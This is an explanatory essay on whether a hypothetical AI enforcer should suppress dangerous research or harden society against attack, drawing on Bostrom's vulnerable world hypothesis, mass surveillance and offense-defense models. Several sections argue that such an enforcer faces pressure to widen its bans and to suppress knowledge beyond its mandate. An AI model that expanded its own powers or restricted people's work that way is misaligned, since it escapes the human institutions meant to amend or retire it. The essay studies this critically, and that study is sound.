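# Should an AI Enforcer Build Defenses or Suppress Dangerous Research?

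## What is an AI enforcer, and what choice does it face?

An AI enforcer is a hypothetical AI system, or an institution run by AI, with the power to prevent a short list of catastrophic acts anywhere in the world and a mandate to do only that. The list would include releasing an engineered pandemic and starting a nuclear war. People who write about the idea expect technology to put mass destruction within reach of more and more actors, and they doubt that ordinary governments could stop them all. An enforcer could respond by keeping anyone from developing the dangerous technologies, or it could make society so hard to damage that attacks mostly fail. No enforcer exists yet, so claims about how one would behave rest on theory, and the only evidence available is about the defenses, many of which people already build.

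An earlier form of the idea is the singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to block any threat to its supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine would qualify. Bostrom also allowed for a machine that people hardly notice from day to day, a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" such as basic security.

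That version comes close to an AI enforcer. But Bostrom's definition depends on what an agency can do, and an enforcer with a narrow mandate but enough power to stop any state from launching a biological weapon could presumably tax that state as well. Bostrom saw the danger in concentrating power this way. When a single state stagnates, its neighbors can overtake it, its people can leave, and better ideas and technologies can come in from outside. None of this can happen under a bad singleton, because there is nothing outside it.

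*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (Neyman, 2025) gives the most concrete sketch of a narrow mandate. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person.) The name comes from the "night-watchman state", a term popularized by the political philosopher Robert Nozick for a government that keeps the peace and does little else. The AI version would stop countries from invading each other, stop large-scale bioterrorism, and stop anyone from building a rival superintelligence that might overpower it. Nation-states would still handle ordinary murders. If the watchman saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would first warn that the invasion would fail and, if the warning did not work, destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. The major powers could amend its duties or retire it by consensus. Neyman also has the watchman block premature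 claims to outer space, AI-backed authoritarianism and extortion in negotiations between countries, which makes the list of duties broad for a minimal mandate.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, gives a theoretical reason to expect this kind of growth. If a system outperforms every human institution at every task, there will always be an argument for giving it another one, so the pressure to widen its mandate never ends. Rost defines such a system, a "bounded superintelligent authority," by five conditions, but proposes no implementation: the system far exceeds human institutions in capability; a constitution confines it to a specified domain, such as monitoring existential risks; lower levels of government keep authority over everything else; human institutions can suspend, replace or dissolve it; and they must periodically reauthorize it. Rost also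 assumes that the system at least tries to do its job. The choice between defense and suppression only makes sense on that assumption, since an enforcer with its own aims would be a different problem.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Much of the case for creating something with so much power comes from a later paper. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back once drawn.

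The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition, which is roughly the world as it stands, has three features. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, global governance has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake. Third, motives vary widely. Most actors want familiar things like money, status and comfort, but a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

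"Devastation" means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts over a decade. Today 15 per cent of the population would be about 1.2 billion people. That is more than double the share of humanity killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. In the Great Depression, world output fell by 15 per cent at most and had largely recovered within a few years. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he was asking what would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures, such as a large increase in surveillance.

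A civilization could be vulnerable in four ways, each of which Bostrom illustrates with an imagined case:

- Type 1, "easy nukes": mass destruction becomes so easy that members of the apocalyptic residual can carry it out. Suppose an atomic bomb had needed only some glass, a piece of metal and a battery.
- Type 2a, "safe first strike": powerful actors acquire strong incentives to use the destructive power they have. Suppose missile submarines had been easy to track, so that whichever superpower struck first would have escaped retaliation.
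- Type 2b, "worse global warming": a great many people each gain from some slightly harmful act, and the sum of those acts is ruinous. Suppose greenhouse gases had been on course to heat the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C.
- Type 0, "surprising strangelets": the disaster is an accident. Suppose a physics experiment that everyone involved thought worth doing set off a reaction that converted the whole planet into an exotic form of matter.

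The enforcer's choice is sharpest in the "easy nukes" case, where the threat comes from small groups that no punishment deters. The more destructive a weapon is, the less easy it has to be to use for the world to count as vulnerable. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubts that the world would count as vulnerable. But it would count as vulnerable if they could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release.

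Shrinking the apocalyptic residual would not help much either. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it, or over 8,000 people today. Nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, and Bostrom treats each order of magnitude in that range as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of would-be attackers therefore helps only in the few cases where all of them would have devastated civilization but half of them could not. He guesses that halving the number would cut the risk by 5 or 10 per cent.

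Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Nielsen contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, and treats the two as ends of a continuum. He also argues that how destructive a technology is depends partly on its surroundings, which matters a great deal for an enforcer. Whether a virus starts a pandemic depends on the immune systems of those exposed to it, and fire is much less dangerous in a society with fire-retardant materials, firefighters and building laws. In a later essay, *Which Future?* (2026), Nielsen proposes asking how vulnerable the world is at a given time, instead of whether it is vulnerable at all.

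Bostrom's own warming example fits this view. To turn warming into a threat to civilization, he has to rule out a defense by stipulating that geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, would not work.

### From research to damage

A dangerous technology does harm only at the end of a series of steps. Someone does the research, the knowledge reaches a person who would misuse it, that person gets the materials and makes an attempt, and the attempt causes damage. An enforcer could intervene at any step.

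The closest published model of such a chain is in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). It runs from the development of an AI capability, through its diffusion and use, to an initial harm and then a wider impact. In one example, a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, breaks into the company's servers and steals its designs. The break-in is the initial harm, and the impact comes when a hostile state buys the designs. Training staff to recognize such emails makes the break-in less likely, while planting false documents on the servers makes the theft less valuable without preventing the break-in.

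Applied to an engineered virus, with the steps adjusted to suit dangerous technology in general, the chain looks like this:

| Step | What happens | What an enforcer could do | Option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | A laboratory learns what makes a virus spread more easily | Forbid or redirect the work | Suppression |
| Knowledge | The laboratory publishes its results | Keep the results secret | Suppression |
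| Access | A would-be attacker orders DNA and equipment | License buyers and restrict sales | Suppression |
| Attempt | The attacker starts to assemble the virus | Detect the preparations and intervene | Preventive policing |
| Damage | The virus reaches people and spreads | Detect it early, clean indoor air, supply vaccines | Defense |

Suppression means preventing a dangerous capability from being developed or spread. Preventive policing means leaving research free but watching people closely enough to stop destructive acts before they happen. Defense, or hardening, means making attacks fail or do less damage, whoever attempts them. These categories overlap somewhat. For example, a company that screens DNA orders restricts access, and it may also catch someone attempting an attack.

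Policing is a third option, but existing frameworks would group it with one or the other of the first two. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) distinguishes preventing a catastrophe, responding before it reaches a global scale, and being resilient enough to survive one that does. A research ban and a police raid would both count as prevention. Bernardi and colleagues separate measures that change which capabilities exist and who has them from measures that help society adapt to those capabilities. The research ban would belong to the first group, and the raid to the second, along with vaccines.

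An enforcer has to distinguish the three because they have different drawbacks. Suppression sacrifices knowledge, some of it useful. Bernardi and colleagues point out that removing virology from an AI system makes it less helpful to medical students as well as to bioterrorists. They add that restriction gets harder as a technology gets cheaper. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 language model cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A regulator who wants to control everyone capable of building such a system has to supervise smaller and smaller actors, and eventually perhaps private individuals. Policing allows the research to continue but reduces privacy.

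Policing is also a serious alternative to defense. Bostrom argues that very intensive surveillance, together with strong global governance, would make it safe to keep inventing even in a vulnerable world. If he is right, an enforcer could leave research alone without building defenses such as air filters. Anyone who prefers defense therefore has to show that it is better than monitoring everyone, which is harder than showing that it is better than banning research.

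### The gap in Bostrom's list

Besides surveillance and global governance, Bostrom considers five more specific countermeasures: trying to stop dangerous information from spreading, restricting access to materials and instruments, deterring attackers by making them more likely to get caught, assessing risks more carefully, and setting up surveillance that can interrupt an attack. All five work before the damage is done, and none makes an attack less harmful once it has happened. Neyman's night watchman similarly audits or blocks the training of rival AIs and watches for bioterrorists, but its duties don't include vaccines or clean air.

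The omission is odd, because Bostrom's account of how a vulnerability ends includes this kind of protection. He writes that the danger in the "easy nukes" case passes when technology makes it "reasonably affordable" to stop nuclear explosions from causing unacceptable damage, or when people lose the ability to produce them.

Bostrom endorses differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that, ideally, the protection arrives first. His conclusion recommends outbreak monitoring, public health capacity and better air filtration. But he expects such measures to contribute only modestly because, he argues, they cover special subsets of scenarios and may work only for a time. There may be no technology that can protect against nuclear explosions, and with some threats destruction might keep its advantage over protection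 however far technology advances.

These are good reasons not to rely on defense alone, but weaker reasons to leave it off the list, since the other options are just as incomplete. Bostrom calls censorship a stopgap at best and admits that restricting materials achieves nothing when the materials are glass, metal and batteries.

Societies sometimes choose defense on a large scale. Nielsen's example is fire safety, on which the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year as of 2014. It funded better materials, building codes, detection and other measures, and still allowed matches to be sold. But fire is easier to defend against than terrorism because, except in cases of arson, nobody is looking for gaps in the defenses. Nielsen also warns that defenses tend to develop only as fast as institutions can act, while a superintelligent AI could uncover new threats much faster.

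An enforcer that relied on suppression would have to keep deciding what people may not find out. If it stopped all invention, it would cause what Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe. Defense seems to avoid this problem, because people who are hard to harm have less reason to fear what their neighbors might discover. Whether it does depends on when defense can actually replace suppression, and on whether an enforcer that chose defense would leave civilization any freer to develop.

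## Why would an enforcer suppress research, and what would that cost?

An enforcer that keeps people from developing a weapon doesn't have to rely on a defense against it. Vaccines, air filters and patched software have to work on the day of the attack, against someone who has had time to look for gaps in them. Some threats may have no defense. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gives the extreme case of a cheap recipe for making a large black hole on the surface of the Earth. The only protection would be to suppress the branches of science that lead to it. Nielsen finds that recipe implausible, but he takes more seriously the threat of gray goo, tiny self-replicating machines that are easy to make and hard to stop. He sees little hope of dealing with them except by preventing their development.

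Suppression is also easiest early on, when few people can do the work. Bostrom suggests that making a new biological weapon might take special equipment and expertise for the first few years, so vetting the staff of one type of laboratory would noticeably reduce the risk. He would also rather have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order than let anyone buy a machine that makes it. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay on whether a ban on advanced AI could last, points to similar bottlenecks in the AI supply chain, where only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages. It adds that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread, because other countries can copy the designs once they exist.

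Nuclear weapons show how well controlling a scarce material can work, even after knowledge of how to build a weapon has spread. In a 1974 book, Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, talked about how simple a crude bomb could be, and at least two people later produced plausible designs of their own. But Nielsen notes that the bottleneck is fissile material, which the nuclear states still control fairly well. No terrorist group or private person is believed ever to have had a nuclear weapon.

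### Stagnation pressure

A ban on dangerous research becomes hard to enforce when none of the ingredients for that research is scarce. The effort required depends on how many people could break the ban and how easily an enforcer could spot them. Technological progress tends to let more people break it and to make them harder to spot.

A rough calculation shows how much the danger grows when everyone, rather than a few specialists, can make a weapon that could devastate civilization in a single use. Bostrom guesses that about one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, the people who would want to use such a weapon. If only 100,000 specialists can make it, and they are no more murderous than anyone else, there is about a 90 per cent chance that none of them wants to use it. If everyone can make it, about 8,000 people will want to use it. If each of them tries once, an enforcer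 can miss only about one attempt in 76,000 to keep the same 90 per cent chance of safety.

Keeping the number of capable people at 100,000 is far easier than catching 8,000 attackers almost without fail. This gives an enforcer an incentive, called stagnation pressure, to keep civilization technologically weak. Even an enforcer that is neither power-hungry nor hostile to science has this incentive if it looks for the easiest way to do its job.

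Suppose an enforcer's job is to prevent engineered pandemics, and it begins by banning only the finished virus. This works as long as making the virus requires a large, well-equipped laboratory. Once companies sell DNA by mail, smaller groups can attempt it, so the enforcer restricts DNA orders. Laboratories then start buying machines that make DNA on the spot, so the enforcer has to license a general-purpose tool that nearly all its owners use for medicine and ordinary biology. If people later find ways to do the same work with common equipment, the only thing left to restrict is the knowledge of how viruses work. Each restriction looks like a small step from the one before, but it affects many more people who never meant any harm.

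Restricting knowledge sacrifices the most benefits, because the same knowledge has so many uses. Nielsen argues that any sufficiently deep understanding of reality is "intrinsically dual use". Quantum mechanics underpinned nuclear weapons, but it also led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, and it is hard to see how anyone could have had one without the other. For most of his life, Nielsen thought that governments should ban harmful applications, such as leaded gasoline, and leave basic research alone, but in his notes on Bostrom's paper he writes that he now doubts whether open, aggressive basic research should go on forever.

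AI policy already faces a similar pressure. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes what would make it harder, or even impossible, for governments to restrain AI later, including the spread of hardware and continued progress in algorithms. A government that wanted to keep that option open would therefore have a reason to slow both now, before any AI system had become too dangerous to allow.

The argument identifies incentives to suppress research but does not prove that an enforcer would act on them. An enforcer that cared about progress might accept harder enforcement to preserve it, and good defenses might make capable people less of a threat. But the narrow mandate that makes an enforcer look safe would not discourage suppression. If its only task is to prevent a short list of disasters, its instructions give it no reason to count a missed cure or a closed physics department as a loss.

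### Banning "easy nukes"

Bostrom's imagined history, in which atomic bombs are easy to make, shows where a determined attempt to suppress research could lead. It begins when Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers that a bomb needs only glass, metal and a battery. Szilard wants other physicists to stop publishing, but few of them will listen unless he explains why, and explaining would spread the secret.

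Suppose he persuades President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. The government cannot explain the ban to the public without revealing the discovery. It has to close university physics departments and force out students and faculty, who then have time to wonder what the secret is. Some of them work it out, and some of those tell their colleagues, if only to show that they know. Someone who opposes the ban may publish the secret. Bostrom points out that when many people can each release a secret on their own, one of them almost certainly will. Even if nobody in the United States talks, scientists abroad will make the same discovery.

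The authorities could restrict the materials instead. Metal is too important to civilization to ban. They could ban glassmaking and confiscate windows, but shards would lie around for years, and people would hide batteries before the police came for them. Bostrom expects nihilists, extortionists and people who just want to see what happens to destroy many cities along the way. In the scenario he calls optimistic, the government responds with paid informants, constant raids on homes and execution on the spot for possessing forbidden materials, and the survivors live without electricity or glass. In the pessimistic one, order collapses until nobody can put a bomb together, and the danger returns as soon as people relearn how to make glass and generate current.

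The American government in this story starts by controlling knowledge, which was the last resort in the virus example. It does so because the bomb's parts are already in every house, so there is no distinctive precursor to control.

An AI enforcer would be more likely than Roosevelt to succeed at suppressing research. A national ban fails when scientists abroad make the same discovery, but an enforcer with worldwide reach could close physics departments everywhere. That would also make suppression much more harmful, because the research couldn't continue in any country.

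### Narrow bans

Bostrom rejects suppression as a general policy. Stopping technological development altogether would require nearly ending inventive activity worldwide. He thinks this is hardly realistic, and that success would mean "permanent stagnation", which he classes as an existential catastrophe. He uses that term for any permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become, even if no one dies.

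Bostrom does support narrow limits, and his main example is laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium with lasers. Anything that lets people make weapons-grade material with less energy or in a smaller building removes an obstacle to building bombs, and he doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power could make up for that. He writes that ideally, enrichment would become harder and more expensive.

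By contrast, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a $1.76 billion laser enrichment plant in Kentucky, the first of its kind, on November 30, 2026, according to WKMS's *Global Laser Enrichment granted license for first-of-its-kind uranium facility in Paducah* (2026). An earlier report, WKMS's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff recommend license for Global Laser Enrichment’s Paducah site* (2026), mentions studies finding that laser methods need less space and power than centrifuges, which is the property that worries Bostrom. The license caps enrichment at 8 per cent uranium-235, far below what weapons designers want, and the company has yet to make its final investment decision, as Fakti.bg's *US approves first laser uranium enrichment plant* notes. But the cap applies only to this plant and doesn't limit what other countries might learn from seeing the method succeed commercially.

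Other narrow bans have held, and they are the best evidence against stagnation pressure. AI Impacts describes how American regulators made new nuclear power plants uneconomical from the late 1970s on. Reactor research slowed around the world, yet innovation continued in other industries and no police state followed. Opposition from scientists and activists has held back even research into geoengineering. Most of these pauses have lasted about 50 years, so they are weak evidence about whether a ban could last for centuries.

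People who want to halt the development of superintelligent AI rely on a similar argument. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contends that most people would hardly notice such a ban, since they do not run huge data centers, and that medical research could go on. A companion page, *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, adds that one more prohibition would not bring totalitarianism, just as nuclear arms treaties did not. But Nora Belrose argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that the global governance needed to enforce a pause would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny. Much of this dispute depends on how many people the authorities would have to supervise. Large data centers are few and easy to find, but if better algorithms let people build dangerous AI on personal computers,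 enforcing a ban would mean monitoring people at home. AI Impacts replies that a long pause would slow algorithmic progress dramatically, as money and talent moved elsewhere.

The historical bans could also fail sometimes without disaster, which might not be true of an enforcer's bans. The Soviet Union signed treaties against biological weapons and went on developing them. A researcher in China genetically modified human embryos before the authorities arrested him. Civilization survived both violations, but an enforcer guarding against a weapon that could kill billions in one use could not accept a record like that. It would therefore have reason to go much further than nuclear regulators ever did.

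### Knowing what to ban

A narrow ban also requires knowing where the danger is. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, to show how each one depends on others and where the black balls are. Such a map would be impossible in Bostrom's original urn metaphor, where the color of each ball is a complete surprise. To recommend favoring safer technologies, Bostrom has to change the metaphor by supposing that the balls have different textures, which give some clue to their color.

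The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 suggests that these clues may not be very good. The bomb's designers expected a blast of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in it would contribute nothing. They were outstanding scientists predicting the behavior of a device they had built, while an enforcer would have to predict what might come out of research that nobody has done yet.

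Ćirković accepts that the problem is hard but thinks people give up too easily. A car has tens of thousands of parts, but mechanics can repair it without knowing every one, because they know what the main groups of parts do and which ones tend to fail. Similarly, an enforcer might manage with a short list of known dangers. Bostrom's list includes bioweapons, laser isotope separation, and any form of geoengineering that would let one person drastically change the climate.

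The analogy is limited because a mechanic knows which parts fail from thousands of similar cars that have already broken down, whereas civilization has no record of previous black balls. A short list would still be worth having because it would cover the dangers people can already see and be far less oppressive than a general ban, but it could not protect against unforeseen dangers. A detailed map of the dangers would also help attackers, and Bostrom warns that assessing risks can increase them by producing dangerous information.

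Even a correct list can do damage, because defenders often need the same research as attackers. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* notes that dangerous technologies, including AI, can also protect people from other threats. The overlap is especially close in virology. The Arc Institute, a research organization, left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2, an AI model of genomes. Nielsen thinks anyone could easily undo this with further training. Some people would have a legitimate reason to do so, since gene therapy relies on viruses that can enter human cells and evade the immune system.

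Rules meant to protect people can also hinder work on defenses. In human challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, and AI Impacts reports that regulation has almost eliminated these trials. Secrecy hinders defense too, because fewer people can work on countermeasures when few know about the threat. An enforcer that suppressed research on a dangerous family of viruses would therefore depend more on its ban, because it would have fewer countermeasures if someone broke it.

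### Watching people instead

Preventive policing, an alternative to both suppression and defense, avoids several of these problems because research on defenses can continue. Bostrom illustrates it with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a human "freedom officer", who can ask the wearer for an explanation or send a drone or the police. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian name to remind readers how people could use such a system.

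Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year. At today's population, that is roughly $1.2 trillion a year. He thinks the system might even save money at that price by preventing ordinary crime. The $140 figure is hypothetical, not a forecast of what the system would cost.

Bostrom's case for continuing research safely depends on both surveillance and global governance strong enough to make every state take part. If even one country refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, attackers could use it as a safe place to prepare an attack on everyone else. An AI enforcer could supply both the surveillance and the governance.

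He concedes that the system could lead to tyranny. Despots could use it to protect themselves from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to find everyone who disagrees. If a bad ideology captured a world government, its hold might be permanent. But he doesn't think it is safe to wait until the system is needed, because building it would take years and a dangerous discovery might give only days or hours of warning. He considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, but admits that this creates a system for "turnkey totalitarianism". He also expects that after the loss of a few cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners if there were 8,000 plotters.

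Ćirković adds that repression might produce more of the people it is supposed to stop. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence. The effect also might not matter much, because if Bostrom is right that halving the number of would-be destroyers barely reduces the risk, doubling their number should barely raise the risk.

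Surveillance gives the watchers power, which is a bigger problem. Nielsen wants systems whose design limits that power, so that nobody has to trust the people in charge. One example is encryption that would let a company screen a DNA order for dangerous sequences without reading the order. He calls the general idea "provably beneficial surveillance" and says nobody yet knows how to achieve it.

Policing does not remove stagnation pressure either. Bostrom says the feasibility of policing depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether the police can tell them apart from innocent activity. A plot that takes five people a year gives the police plenty of time to intervene. If better tools let one person do the same thing in an afternoon, with equipment that everyone owns, even constant surveillance might catch it too late. An enforcer that relied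 on policing would therefore have a reason to keep those tools from being invented.

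## What decides whether defense can keep up with attack?

An enforcer can safely leave research alone only if its defenses keep working as attackers get better tools. Defenders get better tools too, often the same ones, since a criminal can use an AI that finds security flaws and so can the company that wrote the software. Whether defense keeps up depends on which side gains more when both improve. Researchers discuss this in terms of the offense-defense balance, which is how much an attacker has to spend to succeed compared with what the defender spends.

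The balance between offense and defense depends on the kind of attack, its aim and who the opponents are. Strong border defenses might make a country almost impossible to invade but do nothing against missiles, so it makes little sense to ask whether offense or defense is ahead in general. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) adds that "offense-defense balance" can refer to the risk of war, the amount of damage, the vulnerability of a target or the difficulty of an attack, and doubts that an overall verdict would be very useful.

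### Measuring the balance

The balance between attack and defense often changes as both sides spend more. Older definitions treated it as a single number. If an invader must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that this implies $6 million would be just enough against $2 million, and that the same ratio would hold at every scale. But an army can go around a wall that covers half of a border, so a wall that covers all of it is much more than twice as good. France built the Maginot Line along part of its eastern border but, partly because of the cost, did not extend it along the border with Belgium, and Germany took advantage of the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defense would have done notably better if both countries had twice the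 resources.

They replace the single number with a contest success function, which gives the success an attacker can expect for any pair of investments:

E[S] = F(A, D)

A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and S measures the attack's success, such as the number of missiles that hit their target. E[S] is the expected (average) value of S. The investments can be money or capabilities such as soldiers or interceptors.

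Two measures of the balance follow from this function. Success-from-a-ratio is how well the attacker does when the defender spends a fixed multiple, r, of what the attacker spends. The attacker then spends D/r, so the measure is F(D/r, D). Ratio-for-success is the defender's spending divided by the least the attacker could spend to expect a desired result, such as one successful attack. On both measures, a higher value means an easier attack.

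Either measure can change as the defender spends more, even if the attacker keeps pace. Garfinkel and Dafoe model ground invasions and the search for software flaws in detail. In each case, extra investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

### The search for software flaws

A zero-day is a software flaw that an attacker knows about and the defenders do not. The American and Israeli attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility used four zero-days in Windows. A flaw stops being a zero-day when the defenders find it, so both sides have a reason to search for flaws.

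Suppose a system contains N flaws, and each unit of effort finds one flaw until none are left. The attacker finds min(N, A) of them, meaning A or N, whichever is smaller. The defender finds min(N, D) and misses the rest, which make up a share (N − min(N, D)) / N of the total. If the two searches are unrelated, each flaw the attacker finds has that chance of being one the defender missed. The expected number of zero-days is therefore:

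E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Effort by each side | Share of flaws the defender misses | Zero-days the attacker can expect | Least attacker effort to expect one zero-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 per cent | 9 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 50 per cent | 25 | 2 |
| 90 | 10 per cent | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | None | 0 | No amount is enough |

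At low effort the two searches rarely overlap, so most of the flaws the attacker finds are still unknown to the defender. At high effort the defender has found nearly every flaw, so the attacker mostly finds ones the defender already knows. Ratio-for-success, the first column divided by the last, rises and falls in the same way, from 9 to 25 and back to 9.

An enforcer would probably spend much more than any one attacker. If it spends 90 and the attacker spends 20, the attacker can expect only 2 zero-days. That average might be good in ordinary computer security, but it is misleading when a single success would be a catastrophe. Under the same assumptions, an attacker who finds 20 of the 100 flaws has about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 10 that the enforcer missed. If the enforcer missed only one flaw, the chance would still be 20 per cent.

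Large numbers of weak attackers make defense harder. If each of the roughly 8,000 people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual found one of 100 flaws at random, about 80 would find the only one the enforcer had missed. To provide real safety, the enforcer would have to reach saturation, the level of investment at which it has covered every point an attacker could use.

### When new flaws keep appearing

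The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, that the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated, and that the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The second assumption is the least worrying for a defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that the two sides' discoveries might overlap more with highly optimized search tools than with human experts, which would favor the defender because a flaw that both sides find is not a zero-day. They also report that the basic pattern holds under reasonable changes to the model, such as diminishing returns to effort.

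New flaws are a bigger problem. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that any fixed system has a finite number of vulnerabilities. But few important systems stay fixed. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) compares the two situations for defenders who keep testing and repairing an AI system. The defender will eventually stop every attack if the list of possible attacks is finite, each remaining attack has some minimum chance of being discovered in every round of testing, and repairs work and last. With 100 possible attacks and a 5 per cent chance of discovering each one per round, 185 rounds are enough to be 99 per cent sure of having stopped them all.

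But the list grows when an AI system can handle longer conversations, because they make room for attacks that don't fit in shorter ones. The defender might then stop each particular attack eventually but still be open to some attack at every moment, and a persistent attacker needs only one. Majumdar and Chavan also find that faster repair can shorten a break-in without making it less likely, which would not help much if a short break-in were enough to cause a disaster.

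*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models a system in which flaws keep appearing, and the defender takes time to discover each one and then adds it to a queue for patching. Meanwhile, attackers gather around the flaw and attract others. The average number of attacks through each flaw stays finite only if the attackers' growth rate is below both the rate at which the defender discovers flaws and the defender's spare patching capacity (the patching rate minus the rate at which new flaws appear).

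In the main example, the attackers' growth rate is 0.15, the discovery rate is 0.25 and the spare patching capacity is 0.20, giving an average of 34 attacks per flaw. When AI doubles both sides' capabilities, spare patching capacity rises to 1.20 and the discovery rate to 0.50, but the attackers' growth rate rises to 0.55. Attackers now multiply faster than the defender discovers flaws, so the average becomes infinite. Most flaws still attract a limited number of attacks, but a few go undiscovered for so long that they raise the average without limit.

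This result depends on the example's assumptions. Attackers arrive twice as fast, but each one takes as long as before to finish and leave, so the growth rate more than triples. If they also finished twice as fast, the growth rate would be only 0.30, and the same formula would give about 7 attacks per flaw, far fewer than at the start. The average also stays finite in a version of the model where attackers gradually lose interest. So equal progress on both sides can hurt the defender, but it doesn't have to. A more dependable lesson is that finding flaws and fixing them are separate bottlenecks, so an enforcer that could write patches instantly would gain little if it was slow to notice flaws.

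### When a defender can reach saturation

Garfinkel and Dafoe generalize from software to any attack that can come through many different points, such as flaws in a program or places along a border. They give four conditions that together are enough, though not strictly necessary, for rising investment to help attack first and defense later:

- Local defense superiority: where the defender has full coverage, the attacker achieves almost nothing.
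- Defensive saturation: with enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- Gap exploitation: with less investment than that, the attacker is likely to find at least one point where its coverage is much better than the defender's.
- Aggregative success: the whole attack fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at any of them.

A land border meets all four. Suppose an army could attack at any of ten points, only one division fits at each point, and breaking through takes a 2-to-1 advantage. The defender has to spread its divisions evenly because it doesn't know where the attack will come, while the attacker can concentrate. If each side has two divisions, the equivalent of 1.2 attacking divisions gets through. If each side has five, none get through, because half a division at every point is enough to stop a full one. The defender reaches saturation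 with half the force that would fit along the border, and would need even less if its local advantage were bigger.

Missile defense probably fails the saturation condition. To protect a ship completely, a defender would have to fill every path to it with interceptors, but these would get in one another's way, and a ship can carry only so many. Without saturation, some missiles get through at any scale. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a standard formula for this:

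Expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each attacking missile, each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target, and every missile that gets through hits the ship. Then on average 4 missiles out of 100 hit the ship, or 40 out of 1,000. The damage grows in proportion to the number of missiles, even though the ship fires two interceptors at each one.

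A much richer defender could fire four interceptors at each missile, which would reduce the 40 hits to fewer than 2. But it would need 4,000 interceptors and have to buy four more for every missile the attacker added. The formula also assumes that interceptors miss independently of one another, but a decoy that diverts one might divert all four.

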